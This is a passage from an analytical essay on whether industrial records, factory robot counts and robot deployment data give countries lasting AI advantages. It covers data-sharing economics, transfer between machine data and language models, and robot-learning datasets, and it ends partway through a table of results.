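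Because data are non-rival, an economy gains most when many companies use the same data. Jones and Tonetti find that companies may hoard them anyway, for fear that a competitor will use the data to replace them. Hoarding is also easy, because a company can encrypt its records, whereas engineers who change jobs take ideas with them. Jones and Tonetti's remedy is to let consumers own the data about themselves and sell them to everyone. The nearest equivalent in a factory would be to let the manufacturer that uses a robot own the records, rather than the company that built the robot. But unlike most consumers, the manufacturer has competitors, so it would often have the same reason to hoard.

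### When records protect a leader

A company that has accumulated more data than its rivals can still lose its lead. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an established company and a newcomer whose products improve as customers use them, up to some ceiling. In their model, the newcomer can win with less data if its product has a higher ceiling.

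For example, suppose the established product has a basic value of 10 to each customer, and data has added another 5, the most it can add. The newcomer's product also starts at 10 and has gained nothing from data yet, but after a year of use its better algorithm will add 8. The newcomer's product is therefore worth 5 less than the established one in the first year and 3 more in every later year. In the model, the newcomer sells at a loss in the first year and takes the market, unless the companies care very little about later years.

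The advantage also depends on which customers benefit from the data. Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improve the product for everyone, from learning within a user, where the data improve it only for that customer. Google Maps learns mostly across users, while a smart thermostat learns mostly within one. Learning within a user makes existing customers reluctant to leave, but it doesn't help the supplier win new ones.

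An inspection model may be more like the thermostat, since a model trained on one production line often performs poorly on another. If so, a supplier with cameras in a thousand factories may serve them all well but have no great advantage in the next one. A country with many such suppliers would have many good local models, which are worth having but don't add up to a shared body of knowledge.

Hagiu and Wright's less technical article *Is knowledge power?* adds several other limits. A thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, so Nest's early start did not keep competitors out. Rivals can also copy visible improvements, such as a new feature, or buy substitutes for the data. The Japanese start-up VAAK trained its shoplifter-detection software on 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video, but other start-ups could get similar footage fairly easily.

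The strongest argument for a lasting advantage concerns rare events. A driver-assistance system may reach 90 percent accuracy with a moderate amount of data, but need far more to reach the 99.99 percent at which people can trust it. The same could apply to inspection. If a dangerous fault occurs once in a million parts, a line that makes 2 million parts a year would yield about two pictures of it a year. A hundred such lines would yield about two hundred, if the fault looks alike on all of them and someone collects the pictures.

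Few studies measure how quickly returns to data diminish in factories, but Amazon's retail business offers a useful comparison. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examines the accuracy of Amazon's sales forecasts. Statistical theory suggests that errors should shrink as Amazon sells more products and as it accumulates a longer history of each, with diminishing returns in both cases. The forecasts improved roughly with the square root of the number of weeks of history, but having more products made almost no difference.

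Under a square-root rule, a head start matters less every year. When a leader has three years of data and a follower has one, the part of the follower's error that data can reduce is 73 percent larger than the leader's. Seven years later, when the leader has ten years of data and the follower has eight, it is 12 percent larger. The finding about products weakens the argument more, because a country with many factories has breadth of data more than it has long histories. But inspecting welds is a different problem from forecasting toaster sales, and an inspection system may gain more from images of other factories' parts than a forecast gains from data on other products.

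### Two firms that learn from their robots

Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, ask when companies would choose to pool such data. Their model, from July 2026, has two identical firms and two periods. Each firm first decides how much capacity to install, for instance how many robots. The robots make goods and also produce records, and between the periods the firms use these records to make the robots more productive. In the second period a firm can add robots but cannot remove any. Its total profit is

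r·K₁·η(0) − (c₁/2)·K₁² + δ·[r·K₂·η(N) − (c₂/2)·(K₂ − K₁)²]

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of robots the firm has in the first and second periods, and r is the revenue from each unit of output. The learning curve η(N) gives the output per robot after learning from the records of N robots. It is concave, so each addition to the data helps less than the one before. The constants c₁ and c₂ determine the cost of installing robots, which rises faster than their number, and δ is the weight the firm gives to later profit. If the firms keep their data separate, N is the firm's own K₁. If they pool their data, N is the sum of both firms' K₁, and each firm has twice as much data.

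Suppose first that the price stays the same however much the firms sell. Pooling then raises their combined profit, but they install too few robots in the first period. Because the firms are identical, a robot's records are worth the same to both, but its owner counts only its own half of that value. For example, one more robot might cost 100, earn 70 from its own work over the two periods, and produce records worth 20 to each firm. Its owner would get back only 90 and so would not buy it, although the two firms together would get back 110.

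Whether pooling data reduces early investment, compared with keeping it separate, depends on how long the learning curve stays steep. If a firm's robots have already learned almost everything from the rival's records, the firm has less reason to install more of them early. If there is still much to learn, pooling makes every robot more productive in the second period, so owning robots becomes more attractive. Tong and Manea therefore warn that a uniform subsidy for early adoption could be misdirected.

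### When sharing hurts the firms that share

The results change when higher output lowers the price. Pooling data makes both firms more productive at once, and they may lose more from the lower price than they gain from selling more.

Sharing data can leave two competing firms worse off. Suppose the market price is 100 minus their total output, their fleets are fixed and running costs are zero. With separate data, each fleet makes 25 units, so the price is 50 and each firm takes in 1,250. With pooled data, each makes 32 units, so the price falls to 36 and each firm takes in 1,152. Neither firm would gain by cutting its own output to raise the price, since a firm that made 31 units would take in only 1,147.

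If the price instead falls half as fast, so that it is 100 minus half of total output, each firm takes in 1,875 with separate data and 2,176 with pooled data, so sharing pays. Tong and Manea show that, with fixed fleets, whether sharing pays depends on whether the industry's total revenue rises or falls as it sells more. Revenue rises where demand is elastic, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by more than 1 percent. For necessities, whose sales hardly respond to price, sharing tends to reduce revenue.

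They also used a computer to solve a fuller version of the model, in which firms choose their fleets in both periods. More competitors did not always make sharing less attractive. Where demand was elastic, the gain from sharing rose slightly as firms joined the market. In a maturing market the gain shrank gradually, and in a market that could absorb little extra output it was negative throughout.

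Low margins and falling prices in Chinese manufacturing suggest that many companies there would worry about strengthening a competitor, but they do not show whether pooling data would be profitable. Chinese exporters that pooled data could take sales from foreign companies, so demand for their products is more elastic than total demand for the product. Companies that use similar robots to make different things, such as furniture and televisions, do not compete and could share data without lowering each other's prices.

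Tong and Manea conclude that mandatory data sharing is least likely to do good in industries with inelastic demand. But a government may also care about customers, who gain from lower prices. In the first example above, the two firms together lose 196 from pooling their data, while their customers gain 798. The government could compensate the firms and still leave the country better off, at least if the customers live there. However, Hagiu and Wright point out that companies have less reason to compete for the customers who generate data if they expect to have to share it.

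The model is purely theoretical, and it leaves out some ways around the problem, because its firms must share all their data or none and neither can pay the other for it. But it shows a problem for the argument about national data advantages. Data have the most long-run value where the learning curve stays steep, which is also where sharing them strengthens a rival most. Companies are therefore likely to be most protective of the records a national pool would most need.

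### A worked example with factory robots

Robot counts illustrate how much pooling data matters. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of factory robots in operation in 2024 at 2,027,200 in China and 393,700 in the United States, a ratio of 5.15. Suppose that data grows in proportion to the number of robots, and that a model trained on pooled data from N robots has an error proportional to N^(-a), where a measures how quickly more data reduces error. At a = 0.1, doubling the data cuts the error by about 7 percent, and at a = 0.3 by about 19 percent.

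If each country pooled all of its data, China, with 5.15 times as many robots, would have an error 5.15^(-a) times the American one. That is 15 percent lower at a = 0.1 and 39 percent lower at a = 0.3. But if 20 Chinese companies each kept an equal part of the data to themselves, each would have the records of about 101,000 robots and would do worse than an American rival with all the American data.

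| Who pools | China's error at a = 0.1 | China's error at a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pool everything | 15% lower | 39% lower |
| China has 20 separate holders, the US pools everything | 15% higher | 50% higher |
| Both countries have 20 separate holders | 15% lower | 39% lower |
| China pools everything, and so do the US, Japan, South Korea and Germany together | 3% lower | 8% lower |

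The last row uses figures from the International Federation of Robotics, which put China's share of the world's robots in 2024 at 43.5 percent. Japan had 9.7 percent, the United States and South Korea 8.4 percent each, and Germany 6.0 percent, for a combined 32.5 percent. The four countries are no more likely to pool their factory records than Chinese competitors are, but the row illustrates how much a lead in data shrinks when others combine theirs.

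It is just as unrealistic to assume that the United States pools all its data, and when the third row divides both countries equally, China regains its whole advantage. The relevant comparison is between the largest pools on each side. A single Chinese holder would need the records of about 19 percent of China's robots to match all American factories combined. The factory figures also leave out warehouse robots. Amazon has more than twice as many of these as there are robots in all American factories, and it controls their records.

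China's share is still growing. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 354,000 new robots in China in 2025 and almost 38,500 in the United States, a ratio of about nine to one. If the total stocks eventually reached that ratio and each country pooled all its robot data, China's error would be 20 percent lower than the United States' at a = 0.1 and 49 percent lower at a = 0.3. Because returns diminish, nearly doubling China's relative advantage in robots would not come close to doubling its advantage in accuracy.

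Both exponents are assumptions chosen to show a slow and a fairly fast rate of improvement, not measurements from factory robots. The Amazon forecasts would suggest about 0.5 for longer histories and close to zero for more products, so the exponent for a particular task may fall outside the range from 0.1 to 0.3. The formula also lets error keep falling towards zero as data grows, but a real system has some errors that no amount of similar data can remove.

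The assumption that all robots are equally useful is also unsafe. Even excluding arms that only repeat a fixed motion, robots do very different work. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the main buyers in 2025 were the electronics industry (96,400 robots), the car industry (78,900), and the metal and machinery industry (78,700). If data from robots that weld car bodies does little to improve robots that place components on circuit boards, the comparison should be made within each industry, where the ratio could be well above or below 5.15.

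### What companies share in practice

Manufacturers have been slow to pool data even where they might benefit. Small and medium-sized companies make up 98 percent of American manufacturers, according to Ji and colleagues, and most of them produce too little data to train a good model on their own. But they compete partly by keeping secrets. A record of temperatures and machine settings can reveal how a company makes its product, and a customer might use it to bargain for a lower price. Ji and colleagues describe such concerns as a major barrier to sharing data between competitors and within supply chains.

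Their answer is a platform called MyDataCan, which is designed to let manufacturers keep control of their records while researchers build tools with them. The platform encrypts the data, and its methods include federated learning, in which each company trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. Companies could then pool their data while disclosing less of it. The problem in Tong and Manea's model would remain, because a competitor that benefits from the shared AI model becomes more productive even if it never sees the data. The crystal counter that Ji and colleagues built also used images from only one manufacturer, so it shows that such a platform can work but not that competitors would join it.

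Even companies willing to pool their data may have incompatible records. A typical factory has old equipment next to new, each product is slightly different, and companies record the same event in different ways. In the crystal project, changing the camera caused trouble within a single plant, and ten thousand factories would have many more such differences. Somebody has to pay to convert the records, and when data is pooled, much of the benefit goes to others.

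China has the same difficulties. Table.Media's *Sinolytics Radar* reports that Chinese companies are reluctant to share data because of their business interests and the risk to their intellectual property. Lin (2025), in *Study on constraints and policy responses for production and circulation of AI*, describes the country's training data as insufficient, low in quality and scattered, and blames the commercial environment, regulation and the limited use of public data. Z.ai's cofounder, Tang Jie, has likewise complained that good Chinese data are fragmented. Lin and Tang were discussing training data in general, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about machine records.

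The state has tried to change the incentives. According to Luong, the 2023 accounting standards let companies record data on the balance sheet as either intangible assets or inventory. This gives companies a reason to identify and organize their data, but it could either encourage or discourage sharing. A company that treats data as inventory intends to sell them, while one that treats them as an intangible asset may be more careful to keep them exclusive.

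In 2026 the Chinese government turned to industrial datasets in particular. The draft *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (translated by CSET, 2026) describes data as a growing bottleneck, above all for AI that interacts with the physical world. Officials published the draft for comment in April and the final version on 8 June. By official counts, China had created more than 116,000 high-quality datasets by the end of March, while a national platform that opened for trial operation in late April had released 1,350 datasets by the end of May. So far, most of the datasets are not on the platform, though it is new and the two counts may use different definitions.

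Robot makers may be better placed than governments to pool the data, since one maker sells to many factories and can ask for the records in its contracts. Tong and Manea suggest that a supplier might even sell its first robots cheaply to gather data sooner. But foreign companies supplied 45 percent of the robots that Chinese factories installed in 2025, so some of these pools would belong to foreign companies. Some Chinese robot makers, including AgiBot and Fourier, have instead published training datasets openly. That avoids the problem of data being split among twenty holders, but an American company can download the same files, and they are just as useful to it even if others have used them first.

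## Whether machine and process records improve general models

Even if somebody pooled the records of a whole industry, premise 3 would still hold only if those records improved a general model at work unrelated to the machines, such as writing software. Apart from the movements of robots, most industrial data are sensor readings, machine logs, maintenance notes, inspection images, shipping records and grid measurements. Some contain far more that a general model could use than others.

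### A pump's readings and its repair note

Imagine a water pump with a sensor on one bearing. Its record might look like this:

| Date | Vibration (mm/s) | Bearing temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 2.2 | 54 |
| 17 March | 3.4 | 58 |
| 24 March | 5.9 | 67 |
| 25 March, after repair | 2.0 | 53 |

The technician's note might read: "Pump 4 vibrating. Water in bearing grease, outer ring pitted, seal worn. Replaced bearing and seal. Check pumps 3 and 5, seals are the same age."

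A model trained only on the readings can learn that vibration and temperature rise together and can predict the next reading, but it cannot learn that water got into the grease, because an unbalanced shaft or a loose mounting could produce similar readings. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, call many such diagnoses "ill-posed" inverse problems, meaning that the signal alone is not enough to determine the cause. The note gives a cause, a remedy and an inference about two other pumps, which is much closer to the reasoning a general model needs. It is most useful alongside the readings, because the drop on 25 March suggests that the diagnosis was right.

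An error code in a machine log means little without the manual. Shipping records and grid measurements are mostly places, times and quantities. Inspection images contain more detail, but often their only label is "pass" or "reject". *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory's paper on a large model for science, reports that even the captions in scientific papers were too brief to train on, so the lab used other models to write fuller ones.

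An industrial vibration sensor that takes 10,000 readings a second produces 864 million a day. If each reading counts as one token, a thousand such sensors would take six weeks to produce as many tokens as the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3-Max. But nearly all of those readings would come from healthy machines doing the same thing as the day before.

### How researchers measure transfer

Transfer is improvement on one task that comes from training on data from another. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, proposed an early way to measure it. They trained models on ordinary text and then on code in the programming language Python. They then worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the text. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T:

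D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python the model trained on, and N is its number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the researchers estimated k at 19,000, α at 0.18 and β at 0.38. For a model with 100 million parameters and 1 million characters of Python, the formula makes the text worth about 250 million extra characters of Python, or 250 times the Python data. With 10 million characters of Python, the text is worth about 380 million, only 38 times the Python data.

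Transfer helps most when data for the target task are scarce. A factory with few pictures of faulty parts can therefore benefit from starting with a general model. The developer of a general model has much less to gain from transfer, because it already has trillions of tokens of text and code. The formula covers only scarce data. When data were plentiful, small models trained first on text ended up performing worse than models trained on Python alone.

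Transfer also depends on direction, so good transfer from text to Python does not imply good transfer from Python to text. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python as a target. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added the idea of a ceiling, the most that unlimited data from one source could contribute to another task.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have tested transfer between text and machine data mainly by forecasting time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly electricity use.

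The early results were poor. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) tested three popular forecasting methods built on language models by removing the language model or replacing it with a much simpler component. The 13 datasets included readings from electricity transformers and the consumption of 321 electricity customers. Two measures of error per dataset gave 26 comparisons for each method. A simplified version had lower error in all 26 for one method, 22 for another and 19 for the third.

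Later experiments were larger and more favourable. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used 62 datasets with 8 billion observations and kept seven of the datasets out of training. In its better method, a language model trained on text beat the same model with random weights on all 17 test datasets. It also beat a version with no language model on 12 of the 17, including six of the seven kept out of training.

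Qiu and colleagues also found that models trained on many datasets did better than models trained on one in more than 70 percent of tests on familiar kinds of data. On unfamiliar solar power data, their model's error was 0.228, against 0.434 for Chronos, a well-known forecasting model trained on time series. These results support pooling industrial data to improve forecasting, but the gains may not extend to other tasks.

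Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* that the advantage from text can last. Models that started from random weights stopped improving, while models first trained on text kept improving. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*. Text, like many measurements, contains repetition, trends and regular cycles, so a language model already has internal patterns that suit forecasting. In their tests, a model not first trained on text needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

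But improving a model's language ability does not reliably improve its forecasting. Riachi and colleagues found that a version with extra training in following instructions was better at language tasks but worse at forecasting. In *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), newer and larger language models gave worse forecasts than GPT-2. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), still calls the evidence mixed, partly because researchers who remove the language model often change other parts of the system too.

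### From machine data to general ability

All of these experiments test whether text helps with machine data. Premise 3 requires the reverse, that machine data helps general models. No published experiment appears to have added a large body of industrial records to a general model's training and then measured its reasoning, coding or other unrelated abilities.

The closest substitute is a study using artificial data, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on 164 million tokens of generated pattern sequences before the usual training on text. The patterns were on a grid of 144 cells, where each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so a model had to infer the rule to predict what came next.

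Although the patterns contain no words, models first trained on them predicted text up to 6 percent better by a standard measure. They also outperformed models first trained on ten times as much ordinary text. Success on school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. Success on a varied set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent. The gain on a standard programming test was not statistically significant. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also reports benefits for language, code and informal mathematics from data that simple algorithms produce.

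These results make it plausible that sensor records could also help, at least in small models (the largest tested had 3 billion parameters). But they weaken premise 4, since anyone can easily generate such patterns on a computer. Bearing records may also be a poor substitute for the generated patterns, because the researchers chose sequences that were hard to compress and gave each its own rule, whereas a thousand healthy bearings follow much the same physics.

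Evidence from specialised training is less encouraging. The Intern-S1-Pro team warns that mixing highly structured scientific data directly with general text can cause "negative transfer", where training on one kind of data makes a model worse at another. To avoid this, the team rewrote tables as prose, added reasoning steps to answers that lacked them, and marked scientific and general examples with different instructions. Factory records would probably need similar treatment.

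The same laboratory's later model, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), has an optional biology module. Adding it improved biology scores and left general knowledge and reasoning scores about the same. The underlying model was frozen while the module was trained, so large general gains were unlikely. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026) tested whether training on one set of questions about dates and durations helps with another. Across six models, this training made almost no difference, even when both sets needed the same kind of reasoning.

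The usual tests could be missing a benefit of training on machine records. According to *Perceive, Solve, Reason* (2026), benchmarks for general models largely ignore time series, and *Lotus* (2026) describes reasoning directly over numerical signals as still difficult. AGI would have to diagnose pumps as well as write software, so it might need to train on machine records. However, a general model could instead use a separate forecasting model as a tool. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) combines the two without further training, using the language model to take account of written information such as background about the series. In all 16 combinations tested, the forecasts were at least as good as those of the forecasting model alone. A system like this can use industrial data without training the general model on them.

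### BloombergGPT

An older test of how much a company's own data is worth comes from finance. In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, trained its own language model, BloombergGPT. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper from a competing open project, puts the model at about 50 billion parameters, its dataset at 708 billion tokens and its training cost at $2.67 million.

Bloomberg's paper *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a dataset of about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Most of the financial text came from the web, and Bloomberg's own articles and analyses made up less than 1 percent of the whole dataset. The company had decades of experience collecting and sorting financial text, but much of the text was available to others.

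BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than the earlier models Bloomberg compared it with. Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's general model GPT-4 on several of the same public tests, and it beat BloombergGPT on most of them (*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*).

That comparison shows how quickly progress in general models can overtake a specialised one, which is a warning for an industrial company that hopes its archive will keep it ahead. It does not show that financial data are useless, because GPT-4 was also a much more expensive model. The comparison also left out Bloomberg's 12 internal tests, where the company's own data was most likely to help.

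### Where specialised data still matter

Intern-S1-Pro is strong recent evidence on the other side. The model has a trillion parameters and trained on scientific text, images and measurements as well as general data. The laboratory compared it with two leading general models of the time:

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning (SciReasoner) | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
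| Biological sequences (Biology-Instruction) | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Properties of materials (MatBench) | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 93.1 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 74.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

Specialised data gave Intern-S1-Pro a large lead in narrow scientific tasks, but it remained behind in mathematics and programming. It improved on its predecessor in general tests, for example from 86.0 to 93.1 in competition mathematics. But it was also four times as large, so the scientific data may not have caused the improvement. Much of the data came from published papers and public databases, so these results are evidence for the value of specialised data in general, but only indirect evidence for the value of private factory records.

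The laboratory also compared Intern-S1-Pro with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying dataset. The larger general model averaged 52.5 across 21 tasks, against 39.2 for the specialist, and scored higher on 17 of them. Better data preparation may explain part of the difference. If the result holds in industry, a company with valuable records could gain most by giving them to a developer of large general models, and the developer would then share the advantage.

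### Records of expert work

Supporters of the industrial argument could accept all this and reply that sensor readings are the wrong data to test. Industry also produces long records of skilled people solving problems, and these might train general agents. Jeff Bezos makes a related argument for his company Prometheus, which raised $12 billion in June 2026 to build an "artificial general engineer" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation to build AI*). He reportedly believes that nobody learns engineering by reading alone, just as a thousand books on gymnastics would not make him a gymnast (宇航猿, 2026, *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*).

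AI developers already pay for records of office work. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报, explains why. When an employee cannot log in to a website, the support ticket describes the problem, chat messages show engineers looking for the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code archive contains the repair. Together, these records teach an agent how people do the job. A pump's readings, the technician's note, the order for a new seal and the readings after the repair would teach an agent in a similar way.

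Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, provide the best evidence that such lessons carry over to other work. They built a simulated computer-parts retailer with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records, such as customers, orders and products. An AI agent handled customer requests, and another model graded its answers against criteria written by experts. The agent made 16 attempts at each training task, and the training favoured those that met more of the criteria.

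After training on 1,000 tasks, the agent's success rate on new tasks in the same simulation rose from 25.4 to 36.8 percent. It also improved by 7.4 points on a separate test of retail customer service and by 6.8 points on Tool Decathlon, which covers long tasks in 32 software applications. The retail test resembles the training tasks, but Tool Decathlon is broad enough that the gain there suggests a more general skill. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells such simulations. They did not report whether the agent improved at mathematics or science.

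This supports premise 3 for records of skilled work, but it casts some doubt on premise 4. The retailer was fictional, so the useful inputs were experts and a good simulation, which a rival can pay for without owning a factory. Rivals can also buy real records. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) reports that Google paid $10 million for data from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, or less than two cents a message. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes brokers offering companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million for their internal files. These prices show that developers expect such records to help, but according to the MIT Technology Review report, no company has published a test comparing such records with the alternatives.

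Narrow AI also produces few records of this kind. When an inspection system rejects a part, it records its own decision, and a larger model trained on those decisions would mostly learn to reproduce them. An engineer's notes on why the faults began are more useful. A factory can keep such notes without using AI, and it will have fewer of them if AI takes over the diagnosis.

AI agents that work alongside engineers could be an exception, because they can record whole tasks together with the engineers' corrections. But like inspection pictures, these records cannot improve a general model if they stay in the factory.

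## Whether robots at work supply the data for general-purpose robots

Developers can buy or generate substitutes for many industrial records, but records of robots' movements are harder to replace. Language models learned from books, code and web pages that people had already written for other purposes. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that robotics has no such archive, because a record of what a robot saw, what it did and what happened next exists only after somebody runs a robot or a simulation of one. Embodied AI is therefore the strongest case for the industrial argument. General-purpose robots clearly need such records (premise 3), and if the records come mainly from robots at work, countries with few working robots will struggle to get them (premise 4).

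### What a robot learns from

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a typical one on robots with two arms. The policy receives three images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the positions of 14 joints and two grippers. Given an instruction such as "Pack the phone", it returns 30 sets of commands, enough to move the arms for one second. In training, software compares the policy's commands with those in a recording and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference.

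A recording is most useful if it shows how the movements should change when the situation changes. A welding arm that repeats one programmed path every minute completes about 525,000 cycles a year, but a policy could learn the path from the first few, because the arm moves the same way even when the metal is slightly out of place. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, gives this repetition as one reason industry saves little of the data its robots produce.

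### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg's editorial estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest dataset from robots under human remote control held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots took most of a year to collect. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 years to collect a comparable amount of robot data.

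The estimate is plausible in size. If a token is three quarters of a word, someone reading 240 words a minute nonstop would need about 210,000 years to finish the 36 trillion tokens that trained Qwen3-Max. But the estimate does not show how much data a robot needs. A robot may learn more or less from an hour of movement than a language model does from an hour's worth of reading, and a robot policy can start from a model that can already recognise cups and interpret instructions. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg argues that robots will need more data than language models, because acting in the physical world is more complex.

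The rate of collection can also rise. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that training datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. One robotics dataset from 2026 already contains more than 100,000 hours of data, or about 11 years. If such datasets doubled every six months, they would reach 100,000 years of data in about six and a half years. That pace would be harder to keep up than it was for text, because somebody has to perform every hour of movement.

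Goldberg sees problems with three ways of getting the data:

- Remote control is slow, since eight hours of work give eight hours of data.
- Simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but poorly for robots that handle objects. Grip depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it.
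- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot easily recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture.

Goldberg therefore proposes collecting data from robots that do commercial work. Engineers would first use conventional methods to make a robot reliable enough to sell, for a job where the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same. They would then use data from the robot's work to improve it and teach it related jobs. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg cofounded, has done this with machines that sort parcels. Over four years, the machines handled more than 100 million parcels and produced 22 years' worth of data. The company has since moved on to machines that stack parcels. Goldberg describes a similar process at Waymo, whose robotaxis use data from earlier driving to learn skills such as merging on highways.

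Goldberg has a commercial interest in this proposal, but Ambi had 22 years of data, far more than the largest remote-control dataset of the time contained. If China's 2 million factory robots moved for half of each day, they would produce 100,000 years of movement in about five weeks. But most of that movement would be repetitive, and far fewer parcel sorters could provide more variety. Ambi and Waymo are both American, so a country does not need the most factory robots to start collecting data this way.

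### Recording people instead of robots

The largest of the new datasets came mainly from people. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi presented in July 2026, was trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with hand-held grippers. A person does a task with the gripper, holding it like a pair of tongs, while cameras and sensors record its path. The recordings resemble robot data because they link camera images to the gripper's movements, but no robot takes part. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), they come from homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces.

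Xiaomi relied on two of Alibaba's general models. Its policy starts from Qwen3-VL, which can already process images and text, and adds a second network that generates movements. To label the recordings, Xiaomi cut them into short segments and used Qwen3.5-27B to describe how the gripper and objects changed in each. Labeling the whole collection took about two weeks and would have been impractical by hand.

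The policy then had to learn to control actual robots and follow ordinary instructions. For this stage, Xiaomi used about 10,000 hours of data, including more than 7,200 from its own robots in a range of homes. Xiaomi collected these recordings for training, so they are not the kind of deployment data that the industrial argument depends on.

In a separate test, the researchers varied the amount of gripper data, up to about 20,000 hours, and kept the later training the same. The robots then stored shoes, packed bags, organised tables and tidied sofas in rooms they had not seen.

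| Gripper recordings | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of data added 27 percentage points, and the last 10,000 added only six.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports a similar test of another robot model, with a wider range in the amount of training data. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 17.1 percent with 300 hours of data to 27.3 percent with 5,000 hours and 44.1 percent with 30,000. Some of the gain may come from extra computing, since the researchers did not give every version the same amount. In the formula used earlier to compare national robot stocks, these results correspond to an exponent of about 0.09, and Xiaomi's to about 0.3. The assumed range of 0.1 to 0.3 is therefore reasonable, at least for data this varied.

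Video of people working without any gripper can also help. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the position of the wrist and fingers in each frame and converted it into movements for a robot hand with 22 joints. The researchers added about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes, so that the policy could connect human movements to the robot's own. They then gave the robot up to 100 demonstrations of each test task, such as sorting cards or drawing liquid into a syringe.

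This training raised the average success rate by 54 percent compared with a policy trained only on the final demonstrations. As the video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the policy's error in predicting hand movements fell by a similar amount with each doubling, and the robot completed more of its tasks. Months earlier, Goldberg had written that nobody expected software to recover precise finger movements from video in the foreseeable future. The estimates of finger movements in *EgoScale* were still noisy, but they were useful in large numbers. They came from head cameras with a clear view of the hands, which most YouTube videos don't have.

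Human video may be useful only in large datasets. *UniWAM* (2026) combined robot data with an equal amount of first-person human video. The video began to help only once the dataset reached 1,000 hours, and the benefit grew as more data was added.

### Robots that learn from their own work

Recordings of people do not include the mistakes a robot makes. A robot's gripper may slip where a person's hand would not, and small errors can accumulate over a task lasting several minutes. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether groups of robots could correct such mistakes by learning from one another's attempts.

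The first study, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 16 two-armed robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking or correcting grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, and each took three to five minutes.

The policy first trained on older data, including human demonstrations and failed attempts by earlier policies. The 16 robots then worked for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new data, and people stepped in when necessary. A second model, the critic, learned to estimate how likely each movement was to lead to success. The training software adjusted the policy towards movements with higher estimates and regularly sent the new version to every robot.

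| Method | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying human demonstrations | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger, which uses human corrections | 0.85 | 0.73 |
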